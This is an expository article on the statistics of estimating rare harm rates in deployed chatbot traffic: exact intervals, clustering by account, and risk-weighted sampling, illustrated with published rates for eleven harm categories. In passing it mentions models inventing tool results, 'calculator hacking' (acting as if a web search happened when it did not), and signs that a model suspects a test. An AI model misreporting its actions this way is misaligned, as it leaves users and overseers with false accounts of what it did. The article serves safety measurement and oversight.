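# Estimating harm rates across many rare categories of deployed AI behaviour

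## What a harm rate is and why most categories have few cases

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's real use in which the system behaves in a specified harmful way. Companies that run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep lists of these behaviours (for example, help with self-harm, forbidden sexual content and praise for extremist causes) and estimate a rate for each from samples of conversations. Statisticians call the rate prevalence, the word epidemiologists use for the share of a population that has a disease.

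Harm rates are usually small. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The most common severe problem on their list, in which the assistant confirms a user's delusions or supplies fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. They calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. But someone who reads a thousand conversations at random has nearly an even chance of finding no case at all. Most harms on developers' lists are rarer than this one, and developers want a rate for each. Statisticians who estimate poverty or illness in small districts also have few cases to work with, so their methods are the natural place to look for help.

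### The definition of prevalence

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, write measurements of this sort as a template with four slots: the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For a harm rate the amount is a share, the concept is one kind of harm with a written definition (a category), the instances are units of traffic, and the population is all the traffic that the rate should describe. *ASSERT* (2026), which presents a pipeline for auditing AI systems, treats the same four elements as necessary for interpreting any reported rate. Suppose the population has $N$ units, and let $y_{ic}$ equal 1 if unit $i$ shows harm $c$ and 0 if it does not. The prevalence of category $c$ is

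$$r_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{ic}.$$

Multiplying by 100,000 gives a readable number. A prevalence of 0.0037% becomes 3.7 per 100,000.

The formula is simple, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing its inputs, including the definition of what is being counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) found indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 50 per 100,000. A later OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), put self-harm at 3.7 per 100,000 assistant turns (model replies) for GPT-5.4. The two figures don't conflict, because the first counts signs of distress in the conversation and the second counts replies in which the model gave unsafe assistance. A reader who saw both under the heading "self-harm" could easily and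 wrongly conclude that the problem had shrunk by a factor of thirteen.

A harm rate also depends on how severe a case must be to count. Sharma and colleagues grade each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle show at least one of their three main problems at a moderate or severe level. Across all topics, each problem reaches the severe level in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

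### Turns, conversations, users and views

The same behaviour can produce quite different harm rates depending on the unit counted. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over 142,808 publicly shared chatbot conversations. The classifier flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' turns, but 5.8% of conversations contained at least one flagged chatbot turn.

The link between the two numbers is simple. Conversations in the collection averaged 4.62 turns per side, so a rate of 3.2% per turn means about 0.15 flagged chatbot turns per conversation. Had every flagged turn fallen in a different conversation, about 15% of conversations would have contained one. The actual share was 5.8%, so each affected conversation held about two and a half flagged turns on average. In general,

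$$\text{rate per conversation} = \frac{\text{turns per conversation} \times \text{rate per turn}}{\text{harmful turns per affected conversation}}.$$

A product change that leads people to hold longer conversations can therefore raise the conversation rate while the model's behaviour at each turn stays the same. The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison. The classifier flagged the chatbots slightly more often than the users when counted by turn (3.2% against 2.9%), but less often when counted by conversation (5.8% against 6.8%), because the users' flagged turns were spread over more conversations.

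The rate also changes when you count users instead of messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. A user rate also depends on the length of the window, since a person has more chances to send a relevant message in a month than in a week.

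Social media companies mostly count views. Facebook (2019) compared its metric to a measurement of air pollution, where the concentration that people breathe is what matters, and noted that a post with a million views should be a million times likelier to enter the sample. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) separates the two quantities, calling one the prevalence of violating content and the other the prevalence of bad experiences. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the version that Pinterest computes daily. If item $j$ received $C_j$ views and $Y_j$ is 1 when the item breaks a policy, then

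$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

If one of 1,000 posts breaks the rules, 0.1% of posts are bad, but if that post drew 5,000 of the 100,000 total views, 5% of views were of bad content. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so counting turns comes close to counting exposures, except when a conversation is widely shared or an assistant drafts a document that many people read.

For the rest of the argument the unit is the assistant turn. This choice gives long conversations more weight than short ones.

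### Traffic left out

A rate also depends on which traffic it excludes. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, the Enterprise product for companies, the programming interface (API) that other software uses to call the models, the coding agent Codex, and all conversations with file attachments. They also studied only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

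If a fraction $e$ of all turns is missing from the measured slice, the rate for everything is

$$r_{\text{all}} = (1-e)\, r_{\text{in}} + e\, r_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the missing turns made up 40% of traffic and contained extremist content at a rate of 20 per 100,000, compared with the measured 4.6. The overall rate would then be about 10.8 per 100,000, more than twice the measured rate. Labelling more turns inside the slice would not correct this, because $r_{\text{out}}$ is the rate among turns that nobody looked at.

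Excluding some conversations from the sample can remove the ones that matter for a given harm. Sharma and colleagues first ran a screening model that discarded technical conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That suits their subject, which is harm to the user's own judgement, but it would make the same pipeline useless for estimating how often people get help with violence or fraud. Even for their own subject, the screen passed only almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs on to detailed grading.

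The measured harm rate can depend heavily on where the conversations come from. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user turns in the public collection ShareChat, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, two older public collections. Yan and colleagues give self-selection as one reason for ShareChat's low figure, because people tend to publish conversations that they consider presentable. The three collections also differ in models and years, so self-selection probably explains only part of the difference.

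The most extreme case is a sample built to provoke failures. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that estimates of ordinary prevalence based on red-teaming data, in which testers deliberately attack the system, will probably be vastly too high. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this warning. An October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave non-compliant answers in 9% of a test set of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. In ordinary GPT-5 traffic, Williams and colleagues found unsafe self-harm replies in 5.6 of every 100,000 turns, or 0.0056%. The model versions and the grading differ, but those differences are very unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. A more likely explanation is that the test set contained only conversations about suicide and self-harm, while nearly all ordinary turns are about something else.

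### Eleven categories and 50,000 turns

Williams and colleagues developed a way to forecast a new model's harm rates before release, then checked the forecasts against rates measured in real ChatGPT traffic afterwards. They tracked 20 categories. Nine concern conduct such as inventing a tool's results, or signs that the model suspects a test. The other eleven concern disallowed content and serve here as an example of the shortage of cases. The GPT-5.4 rates come from traffic between 12 and 26 March 2026, and the GPT-5.2 rates from traffic between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026.

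| Category | What counts | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 turns | Invented count in 50,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Forbidden sexual content | 110.2 | 88.7 | 49 |
| Harassment | Abuse or threats, hate excluded | 63.4 | 56.0 | 36 |
| Hate | Abuse aimed at protected classes | 39.0 | 17.9 | 17 |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependency on the assistant | 32.1 | 12.6 | 19 |
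| Violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about violent harm | 15.9 | 25.0 | 5 |
| Violence | Forbidden graphic depictions of injury | 13.7 | 11.4 | 9 |
| Sexual minors | Forbidden sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about other illegal conduct | 11.4 | 13.3 | 4 |
| Mental health | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0 |
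| Extremism | Praise, propaganda or help for extremist causes | 4.6 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Self-harm | Unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 5.1 | 1 |

The last column gives fictional counts that a team might find if it drew 50,000 GPT-5.4 turns at random and labelled each one correctly. The example treats the published GPT-5.4 rates as the truth so that we can check how far off any method is. Outside the example, those rates are only an AI judge's outputs on the filtered slice of traffic described above. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the final assistant turn of each sampled conversation. The GPT-5.2 column represents what a developer knows before looking at the new model. Williams and colleagues smoothed those figures slightly so that no category would have a rate of exactly zero.

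The expected number of cases in a sample is the sample size times the rate. For sexual content that is 50,000 × 110.2/100,000, or about 55. For self-harm it is 1.85. The fictional sample contains 152 cases, of which 121 are in the four most common categories and 31 are in the other seven. Mental health has no cases although its true rate is 5.2 per 100,000. This is only mildly surprising, because a sample of this size would contain no mental health cases about 7% of the time.

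With so few cases, a sample can give only a coarse estimate of the rate. One case in 50,000 turns equals 2 per 100,000, so the estimate can be 2 or 4 but never 3.7. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) makes the same calculation for a sample of 100,000, where one event equals 0.001%. At that sample size, a harm needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. To expect 100 cases, a team must label about 91,000 turns for sexual content and 2.7 million for self-harm.

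The number of cases per category also depends on how finely a developer divides harms. *Opir* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose taxonomy has 16 categories at the top level, 126 at the second and 854 at the third. If 152 cases were spread over the 126 second-level labels, each would have about 1.2 on average, though the comparison is loose because some of the taxonomy's labels mark harmless content. Finer categories are more useful to whoever has to fix the problem, but their harm rates are harder to measure.

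The most serious harms are often among the rarest. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* gives child safety as an example of a problem too rare to measure by prevalence. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that simple random samples can contain too few violations to give stable daily figures. They partly solve this by sampling risky content more heavily and then reweighting.

### Groups of traffic and harms on shared traffic

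Small area estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with this kind of scarcity. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) defines the field's task as producing reliable estimates for areas or subgroups whose own samples are too small. The methods borrow information across groups, so the estimate for a county with twelve survey respondents also draws on data from similar counties. Harm categories also have few cases, but estimating their rates is a problem with a different structure.

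In the standard set-up, as *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* (2026) lays it out, a population divides into areas that do not overlap, and each person has one yes-or-no outcome. Area $g$ has its own $N_g$ people and its own prevalence $\theta_g$. The AI equivalent is one harm measured separately by language, product or topic. Sharma and colleagues do this when they report that relationships and lifestyle conversations show their problems about 8% of the time while software development, with around 40% of all use, stays below 1%. Because every conversation belongs to one group, the group rates combine into a total:

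$$\theta = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\theta_g.$$

A judge checks every turn for all eleven harm categories, so the rates have the same denominator and one turn can count in several of them. Averaging the rates doesn't give the share of turns with at least one harm, and adding them gives only an upper limit. In the example, they sum to 311.5 per 100,000. The share could be anywhere from 110.2 per 100,000, if every other harm occurred only in turns that also contained forbidden sexual content, to 311.5, if no turn contained more than one harm.

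Overlap between categories is common in labelled collections. In the benchmark of *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), 5,776 of the 16,423 unsafe samples, or 35.17%, violate two or more categories. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset of questions and answers labelled for 19 harms, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, although most other pairs have low or negative correlations. Neither collection is a random sample of deployed traffic, so these figures show that overlap can be large but don't measure its size in ChatGPT. Overlap also depends on how categories are defined. Williams and colleagues define harassment to exclude hate, so those two should not overlap, while "sexual minors" appears to be a subset of "sexual content".

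Overlap has a statistical price, because the chance errors in two rates then move together. For two rare harms $a$ and $b$ counted in the same random sample, the correlation between the counts is approximately

$$\rho_{ab} \approx \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}},$$

where $r_{ab}$ is the rate of turns that show both. If every "sexual minors" turn also counted as sexual content, $r_{ab}$ would be 12.3 and the correlation about 0.33. A sample that happened to contain too many cases of one would tend to contain too many of the other. With no overlap the correlation is practically zero, even though the sample is the same.

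Labelling errors can also affect several categories at once. If one AI model judges all eleven, a habit such as treating dark fiction as real intent may inflate violence, extremism and self-harm together. The nearest direct evidence comes from essay grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a "halo" in twelve AI judges that scored several traits of the same essays. The parts of the trait scores that the statistical model left unexplained had a mean correlation of 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. That exact figure is not a reliable estimate for safety labels, because it depends heavily on how the analyst calibrates the scores. The same human raters had halos of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Still, when one model supplies all the labels, the assumption that errors are independent across categories needs some defence.

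Small area statisticians have tools for estimating several outcomes on the same people. In *Small Area Estimation Methods for Multivariate Health and Demographic Outcomes*, Schumacher and Wakefield (2025) note that most work in the field concerns single outcomes, and they develop models for several. They estimate children's height-for-age and weight-for-age jointly across regions of Kenya. For each region they compute the two averages and a covariance matrix, a table that records how strongly the sampling errors of the averages move together, and they use this table as an input to their model. Their joint models gave better estimates than separate ones. However, these models borrow information across many regions as well as between the two outcomes. The eleven-category example has a single population and no regions, so any borrowing must be between the harms. A developer who wants a rate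 for each harm by language and product has both several outcomes and many groups.

### Estimate, bias, variance and interval

An estimate is a number computed from a sample to approximate a true rate that nobody can observe. An estimator is the method used to compute it. The simplest estimator divides a category's own count by the sample size, and the result is called the direct estimate. In the example, the direct estimate for sexual content is 49/50,000, or 98 per 100,000, while the true rate is 110.2 per 100,000.

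We can judge a recipe by imagining that we apply it to many fresh samples of 50,000 turns each. Bias is the gap between the average of the resulting estimates and the true rate. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average, and its square root is the standard error. With random sampling and correct labels, the direct estimate has no bias, but it can still vary widely. For self-harm, the true rate is 3.7 per 100,000, and about 96% of samples would contain between zero and four cases, giving estimates from 0 to 8 per 100,000. The standard error is about 2.7 per 100,000, or 74% of the true rate. For sexual content, the standard error is larger, at 14.8 per 100,000, but it is only 13% of the true rate.

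Now take a recipe that ignores the new sample and reuses the GPT-5.2 rate. Its answer is the same whichever turns the team draws, so it has no variance in this sense, and all its error is bias. For self-harm it gives 5.1, a miss of 1.4, which is slightly better than the direct estimate of 2. For hate it gives 17.9 when the truth is 39.0, while the direct estimate of 34 comes far closer. A common overall score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses over all those imagined samples, and it splits neatly:

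$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The old rate scores better than the direct estimate for self-harm (about 2 against 7.4, where lower is better) but much worse for hate (about 445 against 78). So a biased estimate can beat an unbiased one when cases are few, but it can do very badly when the rate has changed. In practice the developer doesn't know which rates have changed.

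An interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance could have moved it. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.048% of conversations contain signs that a user actually adopted a distorted belief, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the procedure's coverage. An ordinary interval of this kind accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. Sharma and colleagues think their estimate is probably a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice often never return to the conversation to say so. Those missing cases could put the true rate above the top of the interval, however many conversations they sampled.

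## What a random sample of traffic can show about one category

When the sampling is random and every label is correct, the only error in a direct estimate comes from chance in which interactions are sampled. Probability theory describes this error well even for a category with one case or none in the sample, but the usual textbook confidence interval uses an approximation that is inaccurate with so few cases.

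### The binomial model and the exact interval

Suppose a category has prevalence $r$ and a team draws $n$ turns at random. The number of harmful turns in the sample, $K$, follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,r^k(1-r)^{n-k}.$$

For a rare harm, these probabilities depend almost entirely on the expected count, $nr$. The expected count for self-harm is 1.85, so about 16% of samples would contain no case, 29% one, 27% two and 17% three. The single case in the fictional sample is therefore unsurprising.

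To get an interval, the team turns the reasoning around and looks for rates that could plausibly have produced the count it saw. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, has two limits, which *Tailored meta-analysis* defines through a pair of equations. For a 95% interval they are

$$P(K\ge k\mid r_L)=0.025,\qquad P(K\le k\mid r_U)=0.025.$$

The four extremism cases in the example give an interval of 2.2 to 20.5 per 100,000, a ninefold range. At the upper limit, a sample would contain about ten cases on average, and only 2.5% of samples would contain four or fewer. At the lower limit, only 2.5% of samples would contain four or more.

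With no cases, the lower limit is zero. The chance of drawing $n$ harmless turns in a row is $(1-r)^n$, and setting this to 0.025 gives the upper limit, $r_U = 1-0.025^{1/n}$, which is the formula that *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* recommends for a failure rate of zero. For mental health, with no cases in 50,000 turns, the upper limit is 7.4 per 100,000. Many people use a cruder version called the rule of three, which allows a 5% chance of error on one side only. Setting $(1-r)^n$ to 0.05 gives $nr\approx 3$, so the upper limit is about $3/n$, or 6 per 100,000 here. Under either method, a zero count in 50,000 turns is compatible with a rate higher than the true rate of self-harm or extremism.

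When an estimate is zero, the standards of the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) require analysts to compute an interval from the sample size and flag the estimate for review by a statistician, who may publish or suppress it, according to slides published by FCSM, a federal committee on survey methods. A developer could reasonably adopt the same rule, since readers may take a bare "0" in a table of harm rates to mean that the harm never happens.

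### Jeffreys smoothing and the failure of the normal interval

A zero is also awkward when somebody wants to compare rates by dividing one by another. Williams and colleagues avoid this by using the Jeffreys estimate:

$$\hat r_J=\frac{K+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

This estimate is the harmful fraction of the sample after adding half a harmful turn and half a harmless one. It is the average of a Beta$(K+\tfrac12,\,n-K+\tfrac12)$ distribution, which describes what a Bayesian analyst who started from a standard vague prior would believe about the rate after seeing the sample. The middle 95% of this distribution gives an interval for the rate, with the lower limit set to zero when the sample contains no harmful turns.

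The table compares these methods on three categories. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Cases | True rate | Direct estimate | Jeffreys estimate | Normal interval | Exact interval | Jeffreys interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.4 | 0 to 5.0 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 3.7 | 2 | 3.0 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 0.05 to 11.1 | 0.2 to 9.3 |
| Extremism | 4 | 4.6 | 8 | 9.0 | 0.2 to 15.8 | 2.2 to 20.5 | 2.7 to 19.0 |

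Mental health is the most common of the three categories, but it has the lowest direct estimate and extremism has the highest. The exact intervals overlap too much to support a ranking.

The Jeffreys estimate for a zero count is somewhat suspect because it depends only on the sample size. With no cases in 50,000 turns it is 1.0 per 100,000, and with no cases in 700,000 it would be 0.07. The estimate keeps a ratio finite, but it contains no information about the harm except that the team found no cases.

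The normal interval in the table is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it for small evaluations of language models. When a model passes or fails every question, the interval shrinks to a point, wrongly implying certainty. In their simulations, where the true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, nominal 95% intervals based on 100 questions contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

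Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal interval adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but for rare harms even 50,000 turns are not enough. By their condition, the lower limit for a large sample falls below zero when there are fewer than about 3.84 cases, however many turns the team labels. The number of cases is what matters, so 50,000 turns with one case of self-harm is a small sample for this purpose.

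The coverage of the normal interval can also change sharply with a small change in the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call its behaviour chaotic and say that textbook rules about when it is safe cannot be trusted. In the running example, if a harm's true rate were 5.9 per 100,000, about 94% of normal intervals from samples of 50,000 would contain it. At 6.0 per 100,000, only about 80% would. Coverage drops because the interval from a sample with exactly one case ends at 5.92 per 100,000, so it includes 5.9 but not 6.0.

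Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys or Wilson interval for small samples. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the estimate. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals to the exact one, which they consider too wide. In samples of 50,000, coverage at the true rate for self-harm is about 84% for the normal interval, 96% for Jeffreys and 99% for the exact interval. At the true rate for mental health, it is 92%, 91% and 98%. Jeffreys does badly there because its interval for a zero count stops at 5.0 per 100,000, and the true rate is 5.2. For a claim that a serious harm is rarer than some limit, the exact interval seems the better choice despite its width, because its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate.

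### Several turns from the same account

The binomial model assumes that draws are independent, but misuse can come in bursts, as when one person asks for dozens of pieces of propaganda in an afternoon. Whether these bursts invalidate the interval depends on how the team drew its sample.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the answer depends on the study's design. If analysts sample some groups and then sample units within them, they must account for the groups they didn't sample. If they draw units purely at random from the whole population, they should make no adjustment, even if units in the same group resemble each other. The paper's simulation randomly sampled 1% of 10 million units in 100 groups. The ordinary standard error for the estimated effect was correct at 0.004, while the standard adjustment for groups inflated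 it to 0.100.

If a team draws each of its 50,000 turns at random from all turns in a fortnight, the exact interval for that fortnight's rate is valid even when one account wrote half of the extremist prompts, because every turn had the same chance of selection.

The situation changes if the team draws accounts first and labels several turns from each. Let $m$ be the number of turns per account and $\rho$ the correlation between two turns from the same account. The survey statistician's design effect, and the effective sample size that follows from it, are

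$$\text{deff}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{deff}}.$$

Suppose a sample again has 50,000 turns, with ten from each of 5,000 accounts. Suppose also that when one turn from an account is extremist, another turn from the same account is extremist 30% of the time. For a rare harm, $\rho$ is then close to 0.3, so the design effect is 3.7 and the effective sample is about 13,500 turns. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 22 per 100,000 instead of 6.

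For counts above zero, a common approach is to replace the actual sample size in the exact formula with the effective sample size. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, a manual for the SAS statistics package, describes this method and credits it to Korn and Graubard. NCHS uses it to decide which percentages are too unreliable to print, and its *Health, United States* replaces those with an asterisk. For the four extremism cases, this method widens the interval from 2.2–20.5 to roughly 0.3–42 per 100,000.

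Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect in language model benchmarks, using sets of 100 mathematics problems that were variants of a limited number of templates. With 100 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the intervals were about as wide but contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which may well be higher than for turns within an account. On a set of software tasks from twelve code repositories, the correlation within repositories was only about 0.04, and the loss of precision was far smaller.

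For a rare harm, the sample gives little information about $\rho$, because even four cases come from at most four accounts. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier data and widened the intervals accordingly, which brought coverage for average scores to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated sets. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated set gave only 85% coverage with ten templates. A developer could similarly use past months of traffic to estimate how tightly each harm clusters by account.

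Accounts also matter when the rate is meant to describe future traffic. If one account produced half of this fortnight's extremist turns and the developer then bans it, the rate may halve without any change in the model. A binomial interval for the fortnight doesn't include this variation. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's rate varied more between weeks of the same deployment than between one deployment and the next, although updates to the system prompt complicate that comparison.

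### How rare an unknown problem could be

The same arithmetic applies to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the hypothesis that no new type of misalignment occurred at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold".

1. They assumed that their audit would recognise any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample.
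2. They assumed that there were at most 10 new types, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold. Dividing the 5% equally leaves 0.5% for each type.
3. They looked for the rate $\theta_\star$ at which a type would appear fewer than 10 times with a probability of only 0.5%:

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(N,\theta_\star)<10\big)=\frac{0.05}{10}.$$

A type needs an expected count of almost exactly 20 to satisfy this condition. With about 700,000 sampled turns, the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, so requiring ten occurrences and allowing for ten types raises the threshold nearly sevenfold. With 50,000 turns, the threshold would be 40 per 100,000, and only two of the eleven categories, sexual content and harassment, would exceed it.

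The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. How reassuring this is depends heavily on the first assumption, that the audit finds every type with ten or more occurrences. If the audit detected only half of occurrences and still needed to detect ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not recognise some kind of deception, no threshold would apply to that kind. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is one retrospective success with "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common. Its rate in GPT-5.4 was 35.2 per 100,000, twelve times the original threshold.

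A serious new type can also fall below the threshold. Extremism had a rate of 0.9 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain about six cases, probably too few to count as a discovery under this rule if nobody had already been tracking extremism.

### Sampling risky items more often

In a uniform sample, nearly all the labels go to harmless turns. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and they suggest skewing the sample toward risky conversations and then correcting for the skew. Pinterest already measures harmful views this way every day, and Dobi and colleagues describe the method in enough detail to follow step by step. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a related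 technique to estimate the chance of a harmful output for one fixed prompt, rather than prevalence in traffic.

Each item $j$ has a number of views $C_j$ and a risk score $s_j$ from an existing safety model. Pinterest gives the item a sampling weight

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

and the chance that any single draw selects it is $p_j=w_j/\sum_k w_k$. The exponent $\nu$ controls how strongly the sample favours items with many views, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly it favours items with high scores. With both at zero, every item has the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that keeps every item eligible, however harmless its score suggests it is. New items that have no score yet receive a stand-in, such as the day's median, so that they stay eligible too.

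Risky items are now overrepresented, so the estimate has to count each of them for less. In $m$ draws, item $j$ comes up $mp_j$ times on average. If each appearance counts as $1/(mp_j)$ items, then every item counts exactly once on average, whatever its score. This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. Pinterest applies it to harmful views and to all views and divides the first by the second:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i/p_i},$$

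where $Y_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th sampled item breaks the policy. The safety model's score affects only which items get a label. A bad score costs precision, but it doesn't shift the estimate up or down systematically.

Hansen-Hurwitz weighting suits samples in which the same item can be drawn more than once. When each item can be drawn only once, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator instead weights each sampled item by $1/\pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is the item's probability of being in the sample. Pinterest usually samples without replacement. As each item arrives, the system draws a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\log(U_j)/w_j$, and keeps the $m$ items with the smallest results. Items with a larger weight $w_j$ tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept. The system never has to hold the whole day's content in memory.

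In production, adding the risk score raised the share of harmful items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. For a category like self-harm, a tenfold gain would raise the expected number of cases in 50,000 labelled items from about two to about 18.

### When one low-score case dominates

The gain depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless items. A small invented example with chatbot turns, where every $C_j$ is 1, shows what can go wrong.

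Out of 1 million turns, a classifier gives 10,000 a score of 0.99 and the other 990,000 a score of 0.01. With $\gamma=1$ and a negligible floor, the two groups have equal total weight, so a sample of 2,000 draws will contain about 1,000 from each. Each high-score draw represents 10 turns, and each low-score draw represents 990.

Suppose that 50 of the high-score turns and 10 of the low-score turns are harmful, so the true rate is 6 per 100,000. A typical sample contains five harmful high-score turns, which represent 50 turns, and no harmful low-score turns, so the estimate is 5 per 100,000. About one sample in a hundred also contains a harmful low-score turn, which represents 990 turns and raises the estimate to 104 per 100,000. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 6 per 100,000 over many samples, but a team that runs it once will get an estimate that is either slightly too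 low or far too high.

The leap is at least noticeable. Pinterest's diagnostics flag days when a few highly weighted items dominate, and it sends those items to experts. Samples without a low-score case are more worrying, because they look fine. If the classifier missed 100 harmful turns instead of 10, the true rate would be 15 per 100,000, and 90% of samples would still contain none of the missed turns. The normal-approximation intervals from those samples would typically run from about 0.6 to 9.4 per 100,000. Across all samples, the interval would contain the true rate only about one time in eight.

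By the rule of three, finding no harm in 1,000 low-score draws is still consistent with a rate of up to 300 per 100,000 among low-score turns, which make up 99% of traffic. A plain random sample of 2,000 turns with no cases would have given a bound of 150 per 100,000. Risk-weighted sampling is therefore a poor way to rule out harm that the classifier can't find, though it works well for measuring harm that the classifier can find.

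A higher floor helps somewhat. In the example with 10 missed turns, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.04 cuts the standard error from 10.2 to 8.6 per 100,000, because each low-score draw now represents about 600 turns instead of 990. The error falls even though the expected number of harmful turns in the sample drops from five to fewer than two.

Pinterest also monitors the effective sample size of the weighted sample, using Kish's formula:

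$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},\qquad a_i=\frac{C_i}{p_i}.$$

It equals $m$ when all items represent the same number of views and shrinks as the weights become unequal. In the example it is about 1,020 out of 2,000. With $\gamma=2$ it would be about 20, and a single harmful low-score turn would add nearly 5,000 per 100,000 to the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 draws per sample. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the intervals by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed them by roughly another 15%. At $\gamma=4$, harmful items made up 20% of the sample, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$ because the effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the draws. They advise using the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough cases.

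However, Kish's formula uses only the weights, not the labels, so it does not capture every loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate in their simulation, the estimates stayed unbiased and the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the effective sample size barely changed. The intervals widened because the sample contained fewer harmful items, so Pinterest also tracks that number.

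One such sample can be used to estimate prevalence in many segments, such as countries or parts of an app. Pinterest stores each sampled item's views by segment, then estimates a segment's prevalence by replacing $C_i$ in the formula with the item's views in that segment. This reduces labelling, but a small segment may still have too few sampled items for a precise estimate. In a simple random sample of 50,000 chatbot turns, a language with 5% of traffic would have about 2,500 turns, and finding no harmful turns among them would only show that the language's rate is probably below 120 per 100,000.

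### Samples with unknown chances of selection

All of these corrections require the team to know each item's chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention, and that conversations selected this way usually aren't a probability sample.

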